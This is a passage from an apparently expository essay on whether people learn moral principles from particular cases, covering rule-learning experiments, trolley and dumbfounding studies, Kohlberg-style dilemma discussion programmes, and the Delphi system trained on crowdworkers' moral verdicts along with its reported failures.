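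The claim that particular judgements come first has much less support if it means that children judge cases before they have any general standard. Many children already apply standards to people and places they have never seen by age three, which is about the youngest age at which researchers can ask them Turiel's questions. Schmidt and colleagues think that before this age children notice only what particular people, such as their parents, expect of them. Children would then move from the particular to the general, but they would start from other people's expectations rather than their own judgements.

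## Adults who infer rules from examples or judge without stating a rule

Three-year-olds have already heard so many rules that researchers can't tell which experiences they learned any particular one from. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing a rule, showing people a few examples of someone breaking it and asking what else it forbids. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) did this with adults in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*. They wanted to explain why people draw fine moral distinctions that nobody seems to have taught them, such as the one between doing something bad and letting it happen.

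Suppose a park warden tells off three people for dropping litter. The rule might be "don't drop litter" or the wider "don't leave litter on the ground", which would also forbid walking past somebody else's crisp packet. All three cases fit both rules, but most of us would guess the first. Nichols and colleagues argued that a guess like this is statistically sound and needs no special moral instinct.

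### The size principle

Their explanation is the size principle, which psychologists had already used to explain how children learn words. When several rules fit the examples, a learner should favour the rule that covers the fewest things, and should favour it more strongly with each new example. If a rule covers a certain number of kinds of act (its size), and the examples are a random selection of what it covers, the probability of getting a particular series of n examples is

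(1/size)ⁿ.

This probability is called the likelihood of the examples under the rule. It is zero if any example doesn't fit.

A new student might see a librarian stop three people, one with an apple, one with a sandwich and one with a bag of nuts. She can think of two rules that would explain this. The narrow one forbids the 4 kinds of snack. The wide one forbids 10 kinds of object, including those snacks, phones and drinks.

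1. Under the narrow rule, the likelihood of the three examples is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64.
2. Under the wide rule, it is (1/10)³, or 1 in 1,000.
3. The examples therefore favour the narrow rule by (10/4)³, about 15.6 to 1.
4. If she thought the two rules equally likely beforehand, the probability of the narrow rule is now 15.6/16.6, or about 0.94.

If the wide rule were in force, it would be a coincidence that the librarian had caught three people with food and nobody with a phone. But the result also depends on the student's priors, which are what she believed before she saw any examples. If she had thought the wide rule nine times as likely as the narrow one, the odds for the narrow rule would now be only about 1.7 to 1. The result also depends on how the examples arose. If the librarian hates crumbs and only looks out for food, the absence of phones is no evidence about the rule.

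### What people infer from a few violations

In the experiments by Nichols and colleagues, participants read about people breaking an unfamiliar rule and then judged whether new acts broke it too. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that participants inferred from a single case of somebody bringing about the forbidden outcome on purpose that the rule didn't apply to people who merely allowed that outcome.

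With only one example, the size principle would favour the narrow rule weakly, by 2.5 to 1 in the library case. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn to expect rules about acts, though a bias towards such rules might instead be innate. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called this kind of learned expectation an overhypothesis. If you open ten bags of marbles and find that the marbles in each bag are all one colour, you can infer the colour of an eleventh bag from a single marble. Similarly, someone who has learned many rules against doing things may need only one example to decide that a new rule is also about acts.

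Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested the size principle by asking whom a rule applies to. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants. For most participants, the inhabitants belonged to two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, and about a third of each group wore ribbons. Participants watched a video in which four ribbon-wearers from one group were each labelled "This is against the rule". They then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule.

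The researchers varied only the relative sizes of the groups. If a rule forbids ribbons to everybody, it would be a striking coincidence for all four rule-breakers to come from a small minority, but not for all four to come from a large majority. The middle column of the table applies the formula above to the island.

| Rule-breakers' group as a share of the island | Probability that the rule covers everyone, with equal priors | Answers that applied the rule to the other group |
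|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |

The answers changed in the predicted direction but by much less than predicted, and people applied the rule to everyone more often than a learner with equal priors would. Partington and colleagues suggest that people may be biased towards inclusive rules, but a bias alone would not produce these numbers. If people's answers reflected their probabilities, the answers in the first row would mean they started out thinking the wide rule was about 240 times as likely as the narrow one, while those in the last row would mean they thought it only about twice as likely. It seems more likely that many of them paid little attention to the sizes of the groups.

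The researchers gave a similar task to 120 children. Seven- and eight-year-olds took the group sizes into account, but five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone, whichever group the rule-breakers came from. So this kind of inference may develop too late to explain the general standards that children apply at three.

The size principle also ranks only rules the learner has already thought of. Participants in the island experiment knew there was a rule, and the group names suggested one way to limit it. A learner therefore needs a set of candidate rules, some idea of how likely each one is, and the concepts used to state them, such as doing, allowing and intending.

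The experimenters told these participants which acts broke the rule, so the participants were generalising from someone else's verdicts, whereas the generalisation claim is about people's own verdicts. According to May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, Nichols thinks that adults tell children rules such as "respect your elders", and that children use examples to infer which cases the rules cover. He does not think that children work out most moral rules from cases.

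The experiments in *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025) come closer to what the claim describes. Participants made moral decisions themselves and learned unfamiliar rules from the corrections they received. Their preferences then shifted towards the new rules when following them led to utilitarian choices, meaning choices that do the most good overall. The corrections still came from somebody else, but the shift depended on the choices the rules led to, which suggests that people don't adopt a rule merely because it fits the corrections.

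### Verdicts that people can't explain

People's moral judgements can follow a pattern that they have trouble putting into words. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) tested three such patterns in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*. They called the patterns principles, but meant only that changing one factor in a story reliably changes the judgement, not that anyone consults a rule.

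In several of their stories, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people:

- Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into its path, so that his body will slow it.
- Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, but lets him fall for the same reason.
- Frank pushes the man off the footbridge himself.
- Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track. As a side effect, the lever also drops a man in front of it there.

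Each of the other stories differs from Evan's in one respect. The researchers used 18 such pairs and asked 332 people to rate each act from forbidden to obligatory. The average ratings differed in the predicted direction in every pair, though the difference in one pair could have been due to chance. Participants then saw some of the pairs again, side by side, and had to explain why they judged one act worse than the other.

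| Pattern in the verdicts | Evan compared with | Gave an adequate explanation | Unsure how to explain it | Denied any moral difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by action is worse than harm by omission | Jeff | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Harm through physical contact is worse than harm without it | Frank | 60% | 4% | 13% |
| Harm intended as a means is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect | Dennis | 32% | 22% | 17% |

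The last row is a problem for Kohlberg's method. Cushman and colleagues point out that researchers in his tradition assumed that people's stated reasons were behind their verdicts. But fewer than a third of the explanations for the intention pairs could account for the verdicts. In 29% of the explanations for these pairs, people claimed to have made a mistake, such as clicking the wrong button, or relied on facts that weren't in the story. Some assumed that the victim would not be harmed, although the story said he would. Only 10% of explanations for the action pairs did either.

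The pattern that people found hardest to explain was also fairly weak. In four of the six intention pairs, the average difference was no more than 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and the pattern did not appear in some later studies when nobody touched the victim. A good explanation also doesn't prove that someone reasoned that way when making the judgement, because they might notice only afterwards that Evan acted and Jeff did not.

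Something like this probably happened with physical contact. Many people could say that contact had made the difference but wouldn't defend the distinction, and one wrote that the view "is hard to justify now". Cushman and colleagues think these people judged by intuition, worked out what separated their two verdicts and then decided it was morally irrelevant. If so, they went from particular verdicts to a general statement, as the generalisation claim describes, but didn't accept it as a principle. People who do get principles from their verdicts must also have some way of deciding which patterns to keep.

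### Keeping a verdict after the reasons fail

In a study from 2000, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Bjorklund and Scott Murphy told students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once. They use contraception, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. Most of the students said this was wrong. An interviewer then challenged their reasons, for instance by reminding them of the contraception when they mentioned birth defects. Many abandoned one reason after another but kept the verdict, saying that they just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. The students had less trouble giving reasons for their judgements about Kohlberg's Heinz dilemma.

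Haidt concluded that moral judgements usually come from quick intuitions, and that people look for reasons afterwards. *Our multi system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) lists studies like this one among the main reasons to doubt that moral judgement is conscious reasoning.

In 2015 Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman questioned whether Haidt's participants had run out of reasons for condemning the incest in his story. Many participants in their own study didn't believe the story's assurances that no harm would come of it. Someone who thinks the couple took a serious risk can condemn them even though it turned out well, just as we condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely. Other participants thought that incest is wrong in itself. Once the researchers counted both as reasons, they found hardly anyone who was dumbfounded.

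Cushman and colleagues had made a related point in 2006. A student who says that brothers and sisters shouldn't sleep together has already stated a standard that fits her verdict. The interviewer then asks her to justify the standard, which is a different task, and everyone eventually runs out of justifications. The preschoolers who explained a punishment by saying "He stole" would also have been stuck if asked to justify the rule against stealing. Dumbfounding is therefore evidence that people hold standards they can't defend, but not that they judge without standards.

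### What if everyone did that?

People can also judge a new kind of case by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. In 2020 Sydney Levine and colleagues tested this with a story about a man who wants to use a new, much more effective hook at a lake where people fish. If only he uses it, the lake will be fine, but if many people do, the fish will die out. In one version many of the others would like to use the hook, and in another hardly anyone would, but nobody else uses it in either version.

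Participants found the man's use of the hook less acceptable when many others would have liked to use it. The actual consequences are the same in both versions, and there is no familiar rule about hooks, so neither can explain the difference. The difference makes sense if participants imagined everyone who wanted to use the hook feeling free to do so. Levine and colleagues found a similar pattern in children's judgements, though the children may not have been able to put the reasoning into words.

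Levine also worked with Edmond Awad and others on a study of when people may jump a queue. Participants judged whether someone could cut in at a deli, at an airport or in a line for a bathroom. They all knew the rule against cutting in, but thought that some people could go ahead, depending on things like how long they would hold up the others. A customer who has already paid and only wants a spoon is a clear exception. People seem to work out such exceptions from what a queue is for, since few have ever learned a list of them.

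Levine and colleagues think people sometimes settle such questions by considering what everyone affected would agree to. *Resource rational contractualism* develops this idea into a general theory of moral judgement and lists Kohlberg among the few earlier researchers who studied moral thinking in terms of agreement.

In these studies, people reason from a general way of thinking to a particular verdict, which is the reverse of the generalisation claim. They may also get a new rule from a single case. Someone who concludes that nobody should use the hook now has a rule about hooks, but has not generalised from earlier verdicts about fishing. It is less clear where this way of thinking comes from, but perhaps people learn it from parents who keep asking "What if everyone did that?"

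### Is some moral structure innate?

John Mikhail, a legal scholar and philosopher, thinks that people can judge unfamiliar cases because part of their moral knowledge is innate. Mikhail (2011), in *Elements of Moral Cognition*, describes a "moral grammar", which he defines as "a complex and largely unconscious system of moral rules, concepts, and principles". The comparison is with Noam Chomsky's view of language. Children hear a limited number of sentences but learn to recognise whether new ones are grammatical, usually without being able to state the rules. Mikhail's argument goes roughly like this:

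1. People judge unfamiliar cases by fine distinctions, such as the one between intended and merely foreseen harm.
2. Many of them can't state these distinctions, so they can hardly have learned them as explicit rules.
3. Children's experience doesn't contain enough information to work the distinctions out.
4. So the mind must supply some of the structure itself.

There is some evidence for the first three steps. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), which Mikhail co-wrote, Hauser, Cushman and colleagues collected verdicts from a large number of people on the web. They found that the verdicts fitted the distinction between intended and foreseen harm, and varied little with gender, age, education, ethnicity or religion. According to Partington and colleagues, parents rarely give young children explicit moral instruction, and when they do it is mostly "no!" or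 "don't!"

Neither finding proves that the structure is innate. People with different religions and levels of education may still have had similar experiences as children, such as getting into more trouble for hurting somebody on purpose.

Learning theorists reject the third step. May explains that the outcomes people intend are a subset of those they foresee. In May's example, a girl might make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or she might set off a fire alarm knowing that he will cry. If adults complain only about intended harm, the size principle favours a rule against intended harm, even if nobody mentions the distinction. In *Rational Rules* (2021), Nichols gives similar explanations for several other features of moral rules, based on general-purpose learning.

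One of these features is what people assume about acts that no rule mentions. Mikhail included such an assumption in his moral grammar, while Nichols thinks people can learn it from the rules they hear. Both worked on a 2023 paper by Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues. *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* describes an experiment about mice on a farm with four barns. Some adults learned only that mice may visit the red and yellow barns. Others learned only that mice must not visit them. Both groups rated how permissible it was to visit the green barn on a scale from 1 to 6. The average rating was 1.9 in the first group and 5.7 in the second.

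So these adults inferred what to assume about unmentioned acts from the kind of rule the teacher had chosen to mention. Children aged four to six also extended rules to the green barn, but Stegall and colleagues found that children and adults drew opposite conclusions about that barn when the rules were about barns that mice have to visit.

A defender of innate structure has two good replies. First, showing that a child could learn a distinction statistically doesn't show that she does, since she would have to hear the right examples at the right age. Second, the statistical explanation depends on her already understanding intending, causing and allowing, which is much of what an innate grammar was supposed to explain. The statistical explanation also has to account for wide rules as well as narrow ones. May points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts and forgotten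 birthdays. Nichols can explain these if children hear enough complaints about them.

The distinctions may not be specifically moral. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the differences between action and omission, and between means and side effects, also affect how people represent events when morality isn't involved. They argue that the differences affect moral verdicts by changing how people represent events. For example, if people see Evan as more of a cause of the man's death than Jeff, they may judge Evan more harshly without a moral rule about actions and omissions. That would leave less for either a moral grammar or moral learning to explain.

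### From one's own verdict to a principle

Growing acceptance of gay people in the United States may be a case of people changing a principle to fit their own judgements. May notes that attitudes changed in many age groups, so younger generations replacing older ones can explain only a little of the change. He suggests that many people learned that a daughter, friend or colleague was gay, continued to love and respect them, and then had to ask how they could accept this relationship but condemn others like it.

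Here a person's verdict on one relationship conflicted with a general standard, and the person changed the standard rather than the verdict, much as people build new stages in Kohlberg's account. This doesn't depend on the size principle or on adding up similar verdicts. May's explanation is plausible, but polls can't confirm it, because the daughter may also have argued with her parents, and they could see opinion changing around them.

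The experiments show a more limited route from cases to general standards. Adults can infer how far a rule reaches from a few cases that someone else has labelled as violations, provided they already have suitable candidate rules in mind. They can also judge new cases in consistent ways that they can't explain. People may also form principles by generalising from their own verdicts, but the experiments don't show that they do. The participants who noticed that physical contact explained the difference between their verdicts came closest, but many of them rejected that distinction.

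## Classroom discussion of dilemmas

From the 1960s on, Kohlberg's colleagues and students tried to move people up the stages by having them hear or discuss arguments about moral dilemmas. Their studies are the main human evidence on the claim that people learn ethics from particular judgements first, because the researchers taught people through cases and then tested them.

### Arguments from one stage up

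Turiel did the first experiment in 1966. He gave children arguments about dilemmas that used reasoning one stage above their own, two stages above or one stage below, and gave a control group none. The arguments supported both sides of each dilemma, so children could not learn from them which answer was right. If people build each stage out of the previous one, arguments from one stage up should change children's reasoning the most, because children should reject reasoning they have outgrown and misunderstand reasoning that is too far ahead.

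Turiel concluded that his results fitted this prediction. But *A Critical Appraisal of the Educational and Psychological Perspectives on Moral Discussion* (Berkowitz, 1981) points out that hardly any of the children had advanced. The control group's scores fell while those of the children who heard arguments from one stage above their own held steady, and Turiel counted the difference as a gain. Comparing children with a control group is normal practice, but on Kohlberg's theory people shouldn't move down at all, so the fall suggests that the scores were unreliable. Turiel later criticised the study himself.

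He had also given the children only one session, and anyone who shared Kohlberg's view of stages would expect them to change more slowly than that. In a similar experiment in 1973, Keasey tested some people the next day and others after two weeks. In the next-day tests, people who had heard arguments from one stage above their own did better than other participants, but in the tests after two weeks they had no advantage. Those who did better the next day may just have remembered the arguments.

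### Blatt's classes

According to Snarey and Samuelson, Kohlberg's doctoral student Moshe Blatt led weekly discussions of hypothetical dilemmas with sixth-graders, who are 11 or 12 years old. Over a third of them moved up a stage during the year, while few students in a control group changed. Blatt and Kohlberg published the work in 1975.

Kohlberg had given more exact figures in his 1971 talk, apparently for the same programme. In the discussion groups, 35% of students moved up one stage, compared with 5% in the control groups. But he put the period at four months and said the students were in junior high and high school.

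If the students who did not move up stayed at the same stage, the average gain was 0.35 of a stage, against 0.05 in the control groups. That is fast compared with the Chicago boys, who usually took years to move up a stage. It also means that about two thirds of the students in the discussions did not change stage.

Ordinary teachers had mixed results. Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues (1977), in *Secondary School Moral Discussion Programmes Led by Social Studies Teachers*, found substantial stage change in some classrooms but not in others. Classes were more likely to develop if they had more discussions and if their students started at a wider range of stages. Snarey and Samuelson describe a review of 13 attempts to use arguments one stage above the students' own. Ten produced significant gains, and the three that didn't tended to be shorter, with as few as one to six sessions.

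### A conflict the student can't settle

Kohlberg thought that a teacher should start by making students dissatisfied with their present idea of what is right, by giving them conflicts for which their principles have "no ready solution". The students then argue about these conflicts with classmates at other stages. In Kohlberg's programme, the teacher had Stage 2 students argue with Stage 3 students, and supported and clarified the Stage 3 arguments. She then had the Stage 3 students argue with Stage 4 students about a new dilemma.

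Suppose a class discusses Maya, who has seen her friend Leo copying in an exam. A boy says she should keep quiet because Leo helps her with her maths, which is a Stage 2 reason. The teacher asks what she should do if Leo is moving away next week. If only favours mattered, Maya would now have no reason to protect him, but the boy still thinks it would be wrong to report a friend. A girl says this is because friends have to be able to trust each other, a Stage 3 reason that explains the boy's view better than his own did. Then another student mentions that the person who lost a prize to Leo is also Maya's friend, so appealing to friendship no longer settles what she should do.

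The teacher in this invented class never says whether Maya should report Leo. If she were teaching by correct verdicts, she would give the answer, move on to the next story and keep correcting the students until they judged every story correctly. The girl in the earlier example was taught about promises this way and learned the wrong principle. Her parents could have discovered this much sooner by asking for the reasons behind her answers.

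However, a learner who is given correct verdicts at least knows which answer the teacher thinks is right. A student could leave the discussion of Maya with a better reason for the wrong answer, and the method includes no step for correcting him.

Kohlberg had seen that telling children the answer doesn't always work. A junior high school teacher told him that she argued against cheating ten times a year and her students still thought it was all right. When his son was six, he said that people don't steal because they're afraid of the police. Kohlberg replied that he and most other people don't steal because they think it's wrong and wouldn't want others to take their things. The boy answered, "I just don't see it," and thought it was "sort of crazy" not to steal if there were no police.

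### What makes a discussion work?

In Kohlberg's account, discussion exposes students to a conflict they can't settle and to better reasons from someone else. An experiment by Berkowitz, Gibbs and John Broughton helps separate these two influences. Pairs of undergraduates discussed written dilemmas in five sessions over about two months, with no teacher or experimenter in the room. Students developed most if their partner was about a third of a stage ahead of them, for instance if both reasoned mainly at Stage 3 but the partner also used some Stage 4 reasons. Students whose partners were at the same stage also discussed dilemmas but developed less, so the conflict alone did not seem to be enough.

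A partner who was two thirds of a stage to a full stage ahead also helped less. This contradicts the usual advice to present arguments from one stage up, but fits the idea behind that advice, that people learn from reasons they can almost produce themselves. The best distance is uncertain, because in a 1982 study by Walker, middle-school students also gained from hearing reasons two stages above their own.

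Teachers may matter less than Kohlberg thought. He asked Berkowitz to examine the transcripts printed with his and Blatt's study. Berkowitz found that Blatt mostly pointed out contradictions, exaggerated what students had said and raised awkward considerations. Blatt seldom gave a clear argument from a higher stage, and none of his remarks were detailed enough to score. Middle-class children in the same study gained almost as much from discussions without a leader.

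Kohlberg reported that when a Stage 3 child argues with a Stage 4 child, the Stage 3 child tends to move up, while the Stage 4 child understands the Stage 3 arguments but doesn't accept them. If this is right, students in a class with mixed stages learn better reasons from one another without being told which reasons are better. A student therefore needs some ability to recognise a better reason before he can come up with it himself. Otherwise he might pick up whichever reason he heard most often, or whichever came from the most popular person in the class.

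### New cases or better vocabulary?

The training claim needs evidence that students do better on dilemmas they haven't discussed. A class that has spent an hour on the Heinz dilemma will have plenty to say about it at the next interview, whether or not anyone's reasoning has changed. When Kohlberg reported his results in 1971, he didn't say whether the test used different dilemmas from the discussions.

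A programme that Samuelson tested in 2007 provides somewhat better evidence. Students discussed moral dilemmas in clips from popular Hollywood films, and afterwards endorsed higher-stage reasoning more than students who hadn't taken part. Scenes from films are unlikely to resemble the stories on a standard test, so these students probably applied something they had learned to new cases.

Students who discussed dilemmas in class may only have learned which phrases sound impressive. Kohlberg thought he could rule this out, because children who were responding to impressive phrases wouldn't prefer reasons from exactly one stage above their own. But Berkowitz points out that they didn't prefer those reasons. When Rest asked people to rank reasons from different stages, they typically chose the highest stage he showed them, which was Stage 6 in his 1973 study. Kohlberg's argument therefore doesn't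 rule out the possibility that they were responding to impressive phrases.

An experiment by Moran and Joniak in 1979 made the problem worse. They worded the lower-stage reasons more elaborately than the higher-stage ones, and people then preferred the lower-stage reasons. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because Boom and colleagues controlled for length and complexity and still found roughly Kohlberg's order. But a student could learn in class to favour talk of rights and social agreements, and gain on a ranking test without reasoning any differently about Heinz. (A language model trained on a great deal of moral writing could do well for the same reason.)

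Students have more trouble bluffing in an interview, because the interviewer keeps asking what they mean. That makes Blatt's results more convincing than a gain on a questionnaire would be. But Kohlberg reported the 35% figure before he and his colleagues revised the scoring manual to give less weight to which values a person names. Under the older scoring, a boy who had picked up the word "rights" from the discussions might have gained a stage.

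The discussion studies can show that people taught through cases move up a stage, meaning that they come to use a different kind of reason. Even a real gain of this kind doesn't show that they have learned a particular principle the teacher had in mind, such as "keep your promises".

### Fifty-five programmes compared

In *Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (1985), Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma combined 55 studies of programmes for improving moral judgement. The participants ranged from junior high school students to adults, and the programmes lasted from a few hours to a year. The programmes included group discussions of dilemmas, psychological development programmes, and ordinary courses in social studies and the humanities.

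Dilemma discussions and psychological development programmes had modest effects on average. Snarey and Samuelson, summarising the same analysis, call the effect of discussion moderate and say that other kinds of programme had smaller effects, with humanities courses having the weakest. Arguing about moral conflicts therefore seems to help students more than just reading about people who face them.

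Programmes of about 3 to 12 weeks worked best. A minimum of a few weeks makes sense if a new way of reasoning takes time to build. The weaker results of year-long programmes are harder to explain if each new conflict gives students another chance to develop. But these were comparisons between different programmes, and the year-long ones may have differed in other ways, such as spending less of each week on discussion.

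Every age group gained, but adults of 24 and over gained more than younger people. The measure may explain part of this difference. All 55 studies used the Defining Issues Test, whose P-score counts only postconventional considerations. A 13-year-old who moved from self-interest to concern for other people's feelings would have progressed as Kohlberg expected at that age, but her P-score might not change.

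Because the test supplies the reasons, the analysis also can't show how much better people became at explaining their own judgements.

### From better reasons to better conduct

Parents and schools usually want a class on moral dilemmas to improve how children behave, not only how they argue. Augusto Blasi reviewed the evidence on reasoning and conduct in *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980) and contrasted two views. On the first, people act mainly from needs and habitual tendencies, so changing how they reason would have little effect on what they do. On the second, moral action is essentially rational, so people who reason differently should act differently.

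Much of the research was about delinquency. In 10 of 15 studies that Blasi examined, delinquent teenagers reasoned at a lower stage than other teenagers, and two reviews in 1990 confirmed the pattern. But this doesn't show that raising a teenager's stage would prevent delinquency. Missing a lot of school, for example, might both lower a teenager's score and leave more time to break the law.

In his 1971 talk, Kohlberg cited a study in which researchers gave 100 sixth-graders a chance to cheat. Of the children at Stages 5 and 6, 20% cheated, compared with 75% of those at lower stages. By 1973, however, Kohlberg thought that people typically don't reach Stages 5 and 6 until their late twenties or later. Under the later scoring, probably none of these 11- and 12-year-olds would have been above Stage 4. We therefore can't conclude that the children who cheated less had principles in Kohlberg's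 sense, though they may well have reasoned better than the others.

Norma Haan, Brewster Smith and Jeanne Block interviewed over 200 Berkeley students who had to decide whether to join an illegal sit-in for free political speech.

| Stage | Joined the sit-in |
|---|---|
| Stage 2 | About 60% |
| Stages 3 and 4 | 10% |
| Stage 5 | About 50% |
| Stage 6 | 80% |

On these figures, a student who moved up from Stage 2 to Stage 3 would become much less likely to join the protest, and one who moved up from Stage 4 to Stage 5 would become much more likely to join. Kohlberg didn't see this as a problem for his theory, because he thought the worth of a protest depends on the protester's reasons. But a teacher who raises her students' stage of reasoning still can't predict what they will do.

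The most direct evidence comes from studies that teach people and then look at their conduct. In 1997 DeHaan and colleagues compared four high-school classes. Students improved in both moral reasoning and moral behaviour in an ethics class and in a combined economics and ethics class, both of which included dilemma discussions. Students did not improve in a class without ethics or in an ethics class that relied on graduate students as role models. The results are encouraging, but with so few classes it is hard to separate the effect of the method from that of the teachers.

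### Schools that make their own rules

Even in 1971, Kohlberg called his discussion programme only "a way station" to genuine moral education. He wanted students to take full part in running a school where justice was "a living matter". According to Snarey and Samuelson, he recognised in 1973 that discussion could slowly change individual students but didn't address the moral atmosphere of their school. Most students who steal or bully will never reach Stage 5, and the school has to deal with them now in any case.

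Kohlberg turned to "just community" schools, where students and teachers make the rules together. He wanted teachers to be able to promote particular values without simply imposing them.

Kohlberg and his colleagues Clark Power and Ann Higgins assessed the progress of a school's rules separately from its students' moral stages. For example, after a theft, a student might propose a rule against stealing from one another. Others might agree to it without yet expecting anyone to follow it. Later they would expect people to follow it and be disappointed when somebody stole again. At the last two points on the scale, students first try to persuade one another to keep the rule, then report those who break it.

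These students presumably knew that stealing was wrong before the first theft, so they don't need to learn it from cases. They come to expect one another to follow a standard they already hold. This purpose differs from Blatt's, and a school could achieve it without anyone moving up a stage.

Some research supports the move to real problems. In a 1980 review, Higgins concluded that the most effective programmes had people discuss real problems in their own family or classroom and gave everyone a say. She worked closely with Kohlberg, so she wasn't a neutral judge, but Walker and Taylor (1991) found something similar in families. Children's later moral development was related to how their parents discussed conflicts from the child's own life, but not to how they discussed hypothetical dilemmas. The parents whose children gained most restated the child's reasoning, asked for the child's opinion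 and offered reasons about one stage above the child's own. But Walker and Taylor didn't assign parents to talk this way, and parents may find it easier to do so with a child who already thinks hard about such things.

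## Training language models on moral cases

A language model is an AI system that learns to continue text by training on large amounts of it. Researchers can then fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and see how it handles cases it has never met. This makes the training claim easier to test than in a classroom, because the researchers know every case they used for fine-tuning and can start again with different ones. But like the girl whose grandmother told her the rule about promises, the model isn't a beginner, because it has already processed a vast amount of writing that includes commandments, advice columns and philosophy.

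### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a system that gave a short verdict on almost any act a visitor typed in. Few projects have relied so heavily on cases. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) explained why they preferred cases to principles. They thought people can follow abstract instructions but AI, "at least in its current form", can't. They also pointed out that people haven't agreed on the general principles of morality, and they didn't think scientists should choose them for everyone.

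The Commonsense Norm Bank contains 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, compiled from existing datasets. The judgements came from paid crowdworkers in the United States, most of them white and educated. Many of the situations came from Reddit. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) write in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that three of the datasets drew largely on a forum where people describe something they did and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong.

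Jiang and colleagues started from T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used a version with extra training in common-sense questions, because a moral verdict often depends on knowing how the world works. For example, a system with no information about electricity can't tell what is wrong with asking a child to touch a socket with a coin. They then fine-tuned this version on the Norm Bank.

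Delphi's developers tested it on situations from the Norm Bank that they had kept out of its training. The table shows how often its verdicts matched the crowdworkers'. It also includes figures for other models, which Jiang, Hwang and colleagues added later in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025).

| System | Verdicts that matched the crowdworkers' |
|---|---|
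| Delphi | 92.8% |
| Delphi with 0.1% of the training examples | 86.9% |
| GPT-3 with some examples in its instructions | 82.8% |
| GPT-4 without examples | 79.5% |
| GPT-3.5 without examples | 79.4% |
| GPT-3 without examples | 60.2% |

Delphi reached most of its accuracy with very few cases. With a thousandth of the training examples, at most about 1,700 verdicts, it scored only about six percentage points lower than with all 1.7 million. T5 had probably already learned a good deal of everyday morality from ordinary text, since 1,700 verdicts are unlikely to contain most of it. The fine-tuning probably mainly taught it which answers these crowdworkers would give and how to phrase them. GPT-3's results suggest the same. It improved by more than 20 points when the researchers showed it some examples, without any further training, and it ended up ahead of the more advanced GPT-4, which was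 shown no examples.

The test also has the same weakness as the twenty stories about promises, in which somebody always cried. Its cases came from the same collection as the training cases, so an accidental pattern in one set would probably appear in the other. If descriptions of unkind acts in the Norm Bank tend to use certain words, a system that had learned only those words would still score well.

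Changing one detail of a case and keeping the rest the same is more informative. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Jiang and colleagues also found that examples with such details were more useful for training. When they trained Delphi on a mixture of bare acts ("speaking") and detailed ones ("speaking loudly in a library"), it matched the crowdworkers 89.7% of the time. When they used only bare acts, it matched them 87.1% of the time, although that training set was seven times as large.

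### What Delphi got wrong

Visitors soon found verdicts that few people would defend. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children "reasonable", spending $15,000 or $15 million "okay", and only spending $15 billion "wasteful". Visitors also easily got racist and sexist answers, and even answers in favour of genocide. The website added a disclaimer within days. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* reports that Delphi judged becoming a robot bad but becoming a cyborg acceptable.

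Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that Delphi had trouble with unlawful acts. In one example, repeated in Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*, it accepted being in a hurry as an excuse for running a red light. Other cases of this kind, such as stealing money to feed your hungry children, are closer to Heinz's. Many people think a good enough reason can excuse breaking the law, but a verdict of "okay" or "wrong" doesn't show how good the reason has to be.

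Talat and colleagues thought that more accurate verdicts wouldn't solve the problem, and called such systems "unsafe at any accuracy". One of their objections was that Delphi averages people's opinions, which is no substitute for ethics.

The way such a system learns makes this objection more precise. Suppose 100 crowdworkers consider whether it's all right to miss a cousin's wedding to study for an exam. Seventy say it's fine and 30 say it's wrong. If p is the probability that the model gives to "fine", training tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

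−(0.7 ln p + 0.3 ln(1 − p)).

If 70 of 100 people judge an action "fine" and 30 disagree, the training loss is smallest when the model gives "fine" a probability of 0.7, so an ideally trained model would reproduce the split exactly. But if the system then prints its most probable answer, it prints "fine" every time. This works like a majority vote, and the output leaves out the 30 people's disagreement and all 100 people's reasons.

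Even a system that reported the split in people's judgements would describe only one group at one time. Talat and colleagues think of ethics as something people keep working out by arguing with one another and dissenting from accepted norms. The change in American attitudes to gay people is an example. Having a gay daughter or friend led some people to reconsider. A model trained on verdicts from before the change would have had no such relationships and would have kept repeating those verdicts.

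They also complained that many judgements in the Norm Bank weren't moral ones. Delphi classed drinking soy milk when you're allergic to soy as bad, which is sensible health advice. It classed cleaning a toilet with a national flag as "indefensible". Turiel would have asked whether the crowdworkers saw this as a moral wrong or a breach of convention. Jiang and colleagues deliberately included both kinds of judgement, because some recent psychologists deny that there is a coherent distinction between them. Whoever is right, a system that learns only from verdicts can't distinguish the two.

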